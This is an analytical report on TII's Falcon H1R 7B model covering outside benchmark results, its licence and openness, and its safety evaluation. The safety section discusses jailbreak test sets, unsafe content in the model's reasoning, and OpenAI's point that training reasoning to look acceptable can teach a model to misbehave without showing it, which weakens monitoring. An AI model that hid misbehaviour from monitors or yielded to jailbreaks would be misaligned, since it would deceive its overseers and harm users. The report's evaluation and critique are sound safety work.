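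Falcon scored 16 on version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which was in use from January to June 2026. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, agent tasks, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability each counted for a quarter of the total. Six of the ten tests also appear in TII's report: GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, IFBench, SciCode, τ²-Bench Telecom and Terminal-Bench Hard. Of the other four, AA-LCR consists of questions about long documents, and three were new to the index: GDPval-AA tests practical office work, AA-Omniscience measures factual knowledge and how often a model makes things up, and CritPt consists of research-level physics problems.

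Even the best models scored far below 100. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 51 when version 4.0 of the index came out. GLM-4.7, an open model many times Falcon's size, scored 42.

Artificial Analysis ranked Falcon among the stronger models with fewer than about 12 billion parameters. Aigazine, a news site that summarised the results, puts it above NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 12B v2 and below Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, which can also read images. Falcon was on the "Pareto frontier" of Artificial Analysis's chart, which means no model of its size or smaller scored higher. The comparison with Nemotron is useful evidence because TII left that hybrid model out of its own comparison.

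### Nine benchmarks tested twice

LLMBase's *tii-uae Models*, a page that republishes results from Artificial Analysis, lists ten scores for Falcon. Nine are for benchmarks that TII also ran:

| Benchmark | Artificial Analysis | TII | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 80.0 | 83.1 | −3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 72.5 | 72.1 | +0.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 72.4 | 68.6 | +3.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.1 | 61.3 | +4.8 |
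| IFBench | 54.4 | 53.4 | +1.0 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 27.8 | 25.4 | +2.4 |
| SciCode | 24.9 | 28.3 | −3.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.8 | 11.1 | −0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 2.3 | 4.9 | −2.6 |
| **Average** | **45.7** | **45.4** | **+0.3** |

Artificial Analysis scored the model higher than TII did on five benchmarks and lower on four, so there is no sign that TII inflated the model's results. This supports only part of TII's claim, which also depends on the scores TII gave rival models.

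The two testers' results for MMLU-Pro, IFBench and Humanity's Last Exam agree to within a point. On τ²-Bench, both used the same model to play the customer and the same limit of 100 steps, and their results differ by eight successes in 342 runs.

Chance could easily explain the difference on AIME25. Artificial Analysis made 10 attempts at each of the 30 problems and TII made 16. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is up to

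√(0.80 × 0.20 / 300 + 0.831 × 0.169 / 480) = 0.029, or 2.9 points,

which is about the size of the gap. An outside score of 80.0 is still very high for such a small model.

On GPQA-Diamond, the gap of 4.8 points amounts to nine or ten of the 198 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance. TII used Artificial Analysis's published prompts and answer-extraction rules, but it stopped each response at 32,768 tokens. Artificial Analysis allows reasoning models the maximum output length stated by their developers. If Falcon was still reasoning when it reached TII's limit, it got no credit for the question. MMLU-Pro had the same limit and shows almost no gap, but its questions are mostly easier, so fewer responses would have run that long. The higher score can't replace the lower one in TII's comparison with larger models, because a longer limit might have helped some of them too.

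The LiveCodeBench results may cover different problems. TII used version 6, and Artificial Analysis doesn't specify a version in its methodology.

The SciCode result is harder to explain, because Falcon scored lower in Artificial Analysis's test than in TII's even though Artificial Analysis includes background notes by scientists in the prompt, which should make the task easier. The time limit for running the model's programs may be one reason. Artificial Analysis stopped programs after 60 seconds until September 2026, when it raised the limit to 300 seconds because it had been failing programs that were correct but slow. If LLMBase's figure dates from before the change, Falcon may have lost some points because of the shorter limit.

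On Terminal-Bench Hard, the scores correspond to three successes in 132 runs for Artificial Analysis and seven in 141 for TII. Artificial Analysis had removed three of the 47 tasks because they depended on outside resources that no longer worked properly. It also stopped each run after two hours or a million input tokens, while TII allowed 24 hours. Both limited runs to 100 rounds of action, and Artificial Analysis says this limit is the one that usually ends a run. With so few successes, the difference could well be due to chance.

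Artificial Analysis's lower score for Falcon on Terminal-Bench Hard, 2.3 percent, affects one of TII's comparisons. TII had already taken the scores of GPT-OSS-20B and Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker from Artificial Analysis, and using the same source for Falcon widens its deficit to them from 5 points to almost 8. TII also says in its launch post that Falcon beats Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on this benchmark. TII measured those models at 2.1 and 2.8 percent, so a score of 2.3 would put Falcon about level with them.

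### Reasoning over long documents

Falcon accepts texts of up to 256,000 tokens, but it answered only about one in ten questions correctly on AA-LCR. This test has 100 questions on sets of company reports, academic papers, legal documents and similar material. Each question comes with roughly 100,000 tokens of text and requires the model to combine information from several documents.

LLMBase gives Falcon's AA-LCR score as 8.7 percent, while Opper's *Falcon-H1R-7B*, which also republishes Artificial Analysis's results, gives 11 percent. A change in grading may explain the difference. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced an update in August that slightly raised scores on tests including AA-LCR. It later corrected 16 of the 100 official answers and warned that scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable. Both scores are poor, and they differ by only about two questions.

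Falcon's base model did much better on RULER, scoring 77.2 percent with 64,000 tokens of text. RULER largely tests finding and tracking items placed in artificial texts, whereas AA-LCR requires reasoning about longer, real documents. TII's training may partly explain the low AA-LCR score. Few of its fine-tuning examples exceeded 36,000 tokens, and the long ones consisted mainly of reasoning traces. Falcon therefore had much practice continuing its own long traces, but apparently little reasoning about 100,000 tokens of source documents. The model can take in 256K tokens, but this does not mean it reasons well over that length.

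### Token use

Falcon generated about 140 million tokens in the evaluation, according to Aigazine. At the 1,500 tokens per second TII measured at batch 64, one GPU would take about 26 hours to generate them.

The total is large partly because the index includes thousands of questions. Humanity's Last Exam alone has 2,158. If Falcon used 20,000 tokens on each, its average in reinforcement learning, that test would account for 43 million tokens. But TII itself reports that Artificial Analysis found the model's output token usage to be "higher", so the number of questions doesn't fully explain the total.

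This counts against TII's claim that Falcon needs fewer tokens than its competitors, at least for ordinary use. TII stopped traces early in its voting tests, but Artificial Analysis does not, so its total is closer to the number of tokens a user would pay for when asking each question once.

TII attributes the high token usage to agent tasks, which it had not optimised the model for, and says Falcon writes out more of its reasoning on them. This is plausible, because an agent task can take dozens of turns and a model that reasons at length before each one will use a lot of tokens. But TII does not break down usage by test, and Falcon's reasoning was already long on mathematics problems, which involve no agent work.

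### TII's reply on the choice of tests

TII makes a similar argument about the score of 16. It says in its launch post that the new version of the index gives more weight to agent tasks and tool use and less to mathematics and standard coding tests, which "naturally favors a different capability profile".

Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index hurt Falcon by dropping the three tests on which the model scored highest, AIME25, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench. VentureBeat noted that AI companies had long cited these tests in their marketing. Falcon averaged 75 percent on them and 28 percent on the seven tests in LLMBase's list that stayed in the index.

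Still, every other model lost the same three tests, and agent tasks account for only part of Falcon's poor results. It also did poorly on SciCode and AA-LCR, which involve no tool use. The agent tests were no surprise either, since TII had chosen τ²-Bench and Terminal-Bench Hard for its own report. Artificial Analysis listed τ²-Bench among Falcon's strengths, but its score of 27.8 percent, while good for a very small model, is less than half of what GPT-OSS-20B and Apriel achieved.

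The index has since moved further in the direction TII described. Three agent tests made up half of the total in version 4.1, according to the weights Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June. That version no longer included IFBench and τ²-Bench Telecom, two of the three tests on which the company had praised Falcon. Version 5.0.1, from November, gives at least 60 percent of the weight to tasks that a model must complete in a series of steps, such as changing real software projects or automating office programs. None of the ten tests from version 4.0 remains in its original form.

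As a result, Falcon's 16 can be compared only with other scores from version 4.0. Opper lists an index score of 7.8 for the model from a "previous version", without saying which. The two scores are on different scales, so the difference doesn't mean that the model got worse or that the first evaluation was wrong.

### Newer small models

Small open models improved quickly in the months after Falcon's release. On April 14, 2026, Artificial Analysis published a comparison of open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored about as high on the index as OpenAI's GPT-5. The index was still on version 4.0, so these scores are on the same scale as Falcon's 16. Aigazine puts Qwen3.5 27B in the mid-40s, apparently also on version 4.0. That model has about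 three and a half times as many parameters as Falcon, well within the range of sizes TII said Falcon could match.

By November, Artificial Analysis was ranking small models on a different scale, the Progress Index. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates a model's general ability from its results on many tests. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* shows twelve entries for eight models, some of which appear at several levels of reasoning effort. The table gives each model's best score:

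| Model | Developer | Parameters | Used per token | Progress Index v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | Nanbeige | 33 billion | all | 306 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | all | 303 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | Institute of Foundation Models | 36 billion | 4 billion | 281 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion | not listed | 267 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | Institute of Foundation Models | 7 billion | all | 263 |
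| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | Alibaba | 36 billion | 3 billion | 261 |
| G9v3-39A5B | AI9Stars | 39 billion | 5 billion | 257 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 30.7 billion | all | 254 |

Neither Falcon nor any NVIDIA model is among them. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, the German edition of the list, has what appears to be a later ranking, with two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, ahead of Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B.

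K2 Horizon 7B is the most direct challenge to Falcon because it is about the same size and also comes from Abu Dhabi. It is the only model in the table with fewer than 27 billion parameters. Its developer, the Institute of Foundation Models, is part of the emirate's AI university. In *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models* (2026), The Express Tribune reports that the institute released six models in September. *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026) reports that one of them is small enough to run on a watch.

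Falcon and K2 Horizon 7B have no published scores on a common index, but both can be compared with Gemma 4 31B. Gemma scored far higher than Falcon on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, and K2 Horizon 7B scored slightly higher than Gemma on the Progress Index. K2 Horizon 7B is therefore very probably the stronger general model, with no more parameters than Falcon. The inference is weaker for contest mathematics, Falcon's strongest area, because the two indexes use different tests and Artificial Analysis no longer reports AIME25 results. A newer model could be better overall and still score lower than Falcon on competition problems.

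Progress has been less even among the smallest models. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* ranks K2 Horizon 3.7B and MiniCPM5-2B highest among models with up to 4 billion parameters, followed by LFM3-1.7B and Qwen3 4B 2507. The Qwen model belongs to the summer 2025 update that TII left out of its comparison, and it still ranked near the top more than a year later.

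### TII's later releases

TII does not appear to have released a successor to Falcon H1R 7B by early December 2026. In its reply to the index results, TII said it expected future Falcon models to include more training for agent tasks, but its releases since then have been smaller or more specialised.

Falcon-H1-Tiny, a family of very small models from early 2026, includes the closest thing to a follow-up to Falcon H1R. Middle East AI News' *TII releases 15 tiny Falcon language models* lists general models for English and other languages with 90 to 100 million parameters, and two reasoning models with 90 and 600 million. In their conclusion, Chaabane and colleagues had named even smaller reasoning models as a direction for future work. According to MENA Startup Digest's *TII Releases 15 Tiny Falcon Models To Power Specialized AI*, the 600-million-parameter model learned from long reasoning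 traces from the start, whereas Falcon H1R first went through general training as a base model. The family also includes a model for tool calling, a skill agents need. TII's *Tiny Models, Real-World Intelligence* presents the family as suited to "edge" devices, which run a model locally instead of sending requests to a data centre.

In October 2026, TII released three models for Arabic. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) describes them: Falcon-Emirati, Falcon-ASR for speech recognition, and an Arabic version of Falcon OCR, which extracts text from images and documents. Falcon-Emirati has 7 billion parameters and builds on Falcon-H1-Arabic, so it shares its origins with Falcon H1R. It scored 84.83 percent on Alyah, a benchmark of Emirati dialect, poetry and heritage, ahead of all the other open models in the test. Falcon-ASR has 1.6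 billion parameters and transcribes Arabic and four European languages. TII again compared a small model with a much larger one, and Falcon-ASR beat a 30-billion-parameter model on Emirati speech, a narrow task for which TII had specifically trained it.

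## Safety tests, licence and openness

Anyone can download Falcon H1R 7B and run it without TII's supervision. How it responds to harmful requests therefore depends on its training, and TII can restrict users only through the licence. TII published a large but limited safety evaluation in the last appendix of the technical report. The licence allows commercial use, but the model TII calls open source doesn't meet the usual definitions of the term.

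### The safety evaluation

Chaabane and colleagues gave the model 81,970 prompts from five families of public safety benchmarks. Most of the prompts ask for something harmful, and some use wording meant to get past a model's refusals. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta with 8 billion parameters, then rated the output as safe or unsafe. It rated the reasoning alone, the final answer alone, and both together. The table gives the percentage it rated safe for eight of the 18 sets of prompts and for the whole collection:

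| Set of prompts | Prompts | Reasoning alone | Answer alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT, adversarial | 30,966 | 92.44 | 98.19 | 98.15 |
| SALAD-Bench, base set | 21,318 | 93.29 | 98.58 | 98.60 |
| ALERT, non-adversarial | 14,763 | 90.92 | 97.72 | 97.70 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | 96.10 | 98.31 | 98.51 |
| AyaRedTeaming | 987 | 89.06 | 96.15 | 96.15 |
| CatHarmfulQA | 550 | 82.16 | 98.00 | 97.82 |
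| XSTest | 450 | 87.07 | 98.00 | 96.44 |
| JailbreakBench, jailbreak prompts | 50 | 80.00 | 90.00 | 90.00 |
| **All 18 sets, weighted by size** | **81,970** | **92.60** | **98.19** | **98.18** |

Llama Guard flagged about 1,480 answers and 6,070 passages of reasoning. These totals mostly reflect two benchmark families, ALERT and SALAD-Bench, which supply 88 percent of the prompts.

Falcon H1R 7B did worst on the smallest set, giving unsafe answers to five of 50 jailbreak prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe answers to such attacks could be anywhere from about 4 to 21 percent. The much larger adversarial part of ALERT led to unsafe answers 1.8 percent of the time, slightly less often than ALERT's plain requests (2.3 percent), though effective attacks should raise the rate. These attacks date from 2024 and probably don't work on Falcon, so the low rate is little evidence of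 how the model would handle newer attacks or ones designed for it.

The perfect score on 100 prompts about copyrighted text is also weak evidence. A judge can't reliably recognise a copied passage without comparing it with the original, and Llama Guard doesn't do that.

### Deliberation or failure

Chaabane and colleagues describe the 5.59-point gap between the safety scores for reasoning and answers as expected. They say that before refusing, the model considers why a request might be harmful, what the user intends and how someone could misuse the answer, so its reasoning contains sensitive material that sets off the classifier. The gap is widest on CatHarmfulQA, where 82.16 percent of the reasoning and 98.0 percent of the answers were rated safe. They say the model reasons at length about harmful categories in that test before refusing, and that low scores for reasoning "do not indicate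 a safety failure".

The totals partly support this. Even if every unsafe answer followed flagged reasoning, more than 4,500 flagged passages, or about three quarters, still led to an answer that Llama Guard rated safe. But the reasoning before a safe answer can still be harmful. A model that worked out a dangerous procedure in full and then left it out of its answer would get the same two scores as one that had only reasoned about why the request was dangerous.

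The ratings of both parts together don't settle the matter. The combined score was 98.18 percent, compared with 92.60 percent for reasoning alone, so Llama Guard passed more than 4,500 outputs whose reasoning it had flagged separately. The refusal at the end may have made the reasoning seem safer, as TII's explanation would suggest, or the classifier may have given most weight to the end of a long text.

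To test TII's explanation, people would have to read a sample of the flagged reasoning and check whether it contains information a reader could use to do harm. If nearly all of it only names the harm or weighs the user's intent, TII is right. The reviewers should also read some reasoning that Llama Guard passed, because a classifier made for ordinary conversations may miss harmful content in thousands of tokens of reasoning.

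TII could also publish how often an unsafe answer follows flagged reasoning. The totals are consistent with any rate from zero to about 24 percent. A high rate would mean that flagged reasoning is a warning sign.

Other reasoning models show a similar gap. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models raised greater safety concerns than their final answers. They also found that a model trained on R1's solutions was less safe than the safety-trained model it started from.

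There is also an argument for tolerating some unsafe content in the reasoning. OpenAI says in its model card for GPT-OSS-20B that it did not train the model's reasoning to look acceptable, because such training can teach a model to misbehave without revealing it in the reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor. OpenAI therefore advises developers to filter the reasoning before showing it to users.

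TII similarly suggests that organisations show users only the final answers and keep the reasoning for auditing or research. This makes sense for a company that runs the model as a service, but anyone who downloads the model gets the reasoning as ordinary text before the answer. Harmful detail in an open-weight model's reasoning is therefore about as serious as harmful detail in its answer.

### What the evaluation leaves out

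TII compared Falcon with seven other models on capability benchmarks but with none on safety, so readers can't tell whether 98.19 percent is good for a model of this type. It didn't run the safety tests on Falcon-H1-7B-Instruct, the conversational model from the same base, though that would have given some idea of how reasoning training affects safety. It also didn't publish safety scores from before reinforcement learning. That stage used only mathematics and could have weakened what the model had learned about refusing from the safety examples in its fine-tuning data.

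The evaluation also uses only Llama Guard to judge responses, with no human review. One of the JailbreakBench sets that TII used is meant for comparing automatic judges with human ratings, but TII reports only Falcon's score on the set's 300 prompts.

A model that refused every request would score close to 100 percent on this evaluation. TII could have used XSTest to check for excessive refusals, because 250 of its 450 prompts are harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. But TII reports only how many responses were safe, not how many of the harmless questions the model answered. Including these questions also raises the safety score. If all nine unsafe answers were to the other 200 prompts, the model failed on 4.5 percent of those, compared with 2 percent of all 450.

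TII also ran no tests of dangerous capabilities, such as how much the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Refusal tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can change that by training the model further. OpenAI therefore trained a version of the larger GPT-OSS model for harmful uses and tested it. Falcon is probably less dangerous than most larger open models, given its poor results on knowledge and agent tasks, but nobody has published a direct test.

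TII's model card on Hugging Face has benchmark tables and instructions for running the model, but no section on safety or limitations, so most users won't see even the safety tests that TII did run.

### Which licence applies

TII says in its launch post that the model comes under the "Falcon LLM license", but none of the current licences on its website has exactly that name. Its terms page lists four licences, three of which each cover one older model (Falcon 180B, Falcon 2 11B and Falcon Mamba 7B). The fourth, the "TII Falcon License" of December 2024 (TII, 2024), applies to any model that carries its copyright notice, so it very probably governs Falcon H1R.

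TII could easily make the terms clearer. *Falcon Models*, a list on its website, mentions the terms and the use policy for several older models but not for Falcon H1R. The December 2024 policy is on a separate page headed "TII Falcon 3 License", after the models TII was releasing at the time.

VentureBeat's *TII's Falcon H1R 7B can out-reason models up to 7x its size* calls the licence "Falcon LLM License 1.0". That is almost the title of a May 2023 licence that required some commercial users to pay royalties. The 2023 licence can't apply to Falcon H1R 7B, because it covers only the six models it lists.

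### What users may do

Under the December 2024 licence, anyone may use, modify and distribute the model free of charge, including commercially. The copyright permission is worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable, and TII offers no warranty. The main obligations concern people who pass the model on or build something from it:

- They must give recipients a copy of the licence and mark any files they have changed.
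- They must include the use restrictions, as enforceable terms, in any agreement that covers the model or a modified version.
- In any public statement about a modified version, they must say prominently that it "is built using artificial intelligence technology from the Technology Innovation Institute".

VentureBeat quotes the attribution sentence with the words "Falcon LLM technology", which come from the older licences. The licence has no clause that ends it automatically if someone breaks the use policy, although VentureBeat reports that it does. Only the patent permission ends automatically, when a user sues anyone on the grounds that the model infringes a patent. TII could still argue that someone who breaks the policy is no longer using the model under the licence, since every permission is subject to the licence's terms.

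The December 2024 licence is looser than its predecessors in two ways. It no longer requires separate permission to offer the model to others as a hosted service, as the Falcon 180B licence did. The May 2023 licence also treated any model trained on Falcon's output as a derivative work, with the obligations that follow. The new licence drops that wording, which matters for a reasoning model because developers often train new models on the reasoning traces of existing ones. They still may not use the output to create anything for a purpose the use policy forbids.

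TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) has four prohibitions. Users may not use the model:

1. in any way that breaks an applicable law, from local to international
2. to exploit or harm minors or other living beings, or to try to
3. to generate or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others
4. to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others

The policy is short, and parts of it are very broad. Its ban on disparaging people could cover a harsh but accurate restaurant review, and its ban on harming living beings could cover pest control. TII presumably has no interest in pursuing such cases, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the actual wording.

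TII can also change the policy. In the licence, TII defines it as the latest version on its website and tells users to check for updates, which The Decoder mentioned in its report on the release. TII could therefore prohibit a company's use of Falcon H1R after the company has built a product on it, even though the licence is irrevocable. So far TII has not added restrictions. The four prohibitions are the same in all the policies on its site, the oldest from September 2023.

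### The dispute over "open source"

TII describes the licence under the heading "Open Source Commitment" in its launch post and "Open Source and Community Driven" in its press release. Critics have objected to such language since the first Falcon models.

The May 2023 licence for Falcon 40B (TII, 2023) required anyone who wanted to make money from the model to apply for permission, and set a default royalty of 10 percent of yearly revenue above $1 million. TII warned that the licence differed from other "open source" licences. On May 31, TII dropped the royalties. *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (TII, 2023) announced that the model would use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what the model is used for.

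TII released Falcon 180B in September 2023, again under a custom licence, which was based on Apache 2.0 but added a use policy and the limit on hosting. In the Hugging Face discussion *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, one user called the return to restrictive licensing disappointing. Another pointed out that TII owned both models and could license them as it pleased.

Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) asked whether Falcon 180B was an example of "openwashing", the practice of calling something open when its terms are not. Its author, Alek Tarkowski, argued that the licence's limits on harmful uses and on hosting both broke the open-source standard but should be considered separately. Some people see limits on harmful uses as a reasonable way to balance sharing against risk. The hosting limit was harder to defend because it restricted competition between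 cloud providers, and Amazon, whose cloud TII had used to train the model, was already offering it. Falcon H1R's licence limits harmful uses but not hosting, so the stronger objection, about competition, no longer applies.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has since published a definition for AI. The Digital Insider's *Industry leaders back open-source AI definition* lists the four freedoms it requires: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Falcon H1R fails the first requirement because its use policy rules out some purposes. It also falls short on sharing, because anyone who passes the model on has to impose the same policy.

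The model would not qualify as open source even under Apache 2.0. *The Open Source AI Definition*, from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), requires "open source weights" to come with the code used to produce them and information about the training data. The OSI must also approve the legal terms, according to its FAQ. TII has published neither the complete training code nor a list of the datasets it used.

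TII's licence makes a similar distinction. It defines the "source" form of a work as the one best suited to making changes, and gives training datasets as an example. Under the licence, a trained model counts as "object" form, like a compiled program, and TII initially releases its models only in that form. By these definitions, TII has not released the source. The comparison with compiled software is a little harsh, though, because developers can adapt a trained model by training it further, which is much easier than changing a compiled program.

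Few well-known models pass this test. OSPO Alliance (2025) states in slides about the definition that none of the top commercial releases met it. The slides call version 1.0 "a conversation starter" and include a proposal to resolve major issues by the end of 2026. Falcon H1R's position is therefore common, and "open weights" describes the model accurately.

### What TII published

The technical report is detailed about methods and settings, but outsiders could not repeat the training from what TII has released:

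| Item | Published |
|---|---|
| Final trained parameters | yes |
| Code for running the model | yes, in several public libraries |
| Architecture and main training settings | yes |
| Complete training code | no, only improvements to public libraries |
| The 3.1 million fine-tuning examples | no |
| Names of the source datasets and the teacher model | no |
| Problems used in reinforcement learning | no |
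| The model as it was before reinforcement learning | no |
| Responses and ratings from the safety tests | no |

The improvements to public libraries include changes to verl, which TII used for training, and support for Falcon-H1 in Liger Kernel, which reduces the memory that training needs. These help other developers train Falcon models on their own data. The release does not include the version from before reinforcement learning, which researchers could have used to measure what that stage added and check whether it affected safety.

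Other developers of small reasoning models have released more than TII has. Guha and colleagues published the training data for OpenThinker3-7B, and Abu Dhabi's Institute of Foundation Models released training data and code with the six models it launched in September 2026.

OSAI Index's *Falcon*, an entry in a European index of AI openness, assesses the related Falcon-H1-34B-Instruct. According to the entry, TII has provided downloadable weights, a thorough model card and a description of the hardware, but no training code or peer-reviewed paper. The entry lists the Falcon LLM License as "not an open license". It also reports that TII has released only a small sample of the base model's training data, but this is based on a description of the first Falcon models from 2023, and TII may have used quite different data for Falcon-H1.

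Artificial Analysis's Openness Index scores models on how freely people can use them and how much their developers disclose about data and methods. Aigazine's *NVDA-Linked AI Benchmarks* reports a score of 44 out of 100 for Falcon H1R, but doesn't show how many points the model lost for its licence and how many for its unpublished data.
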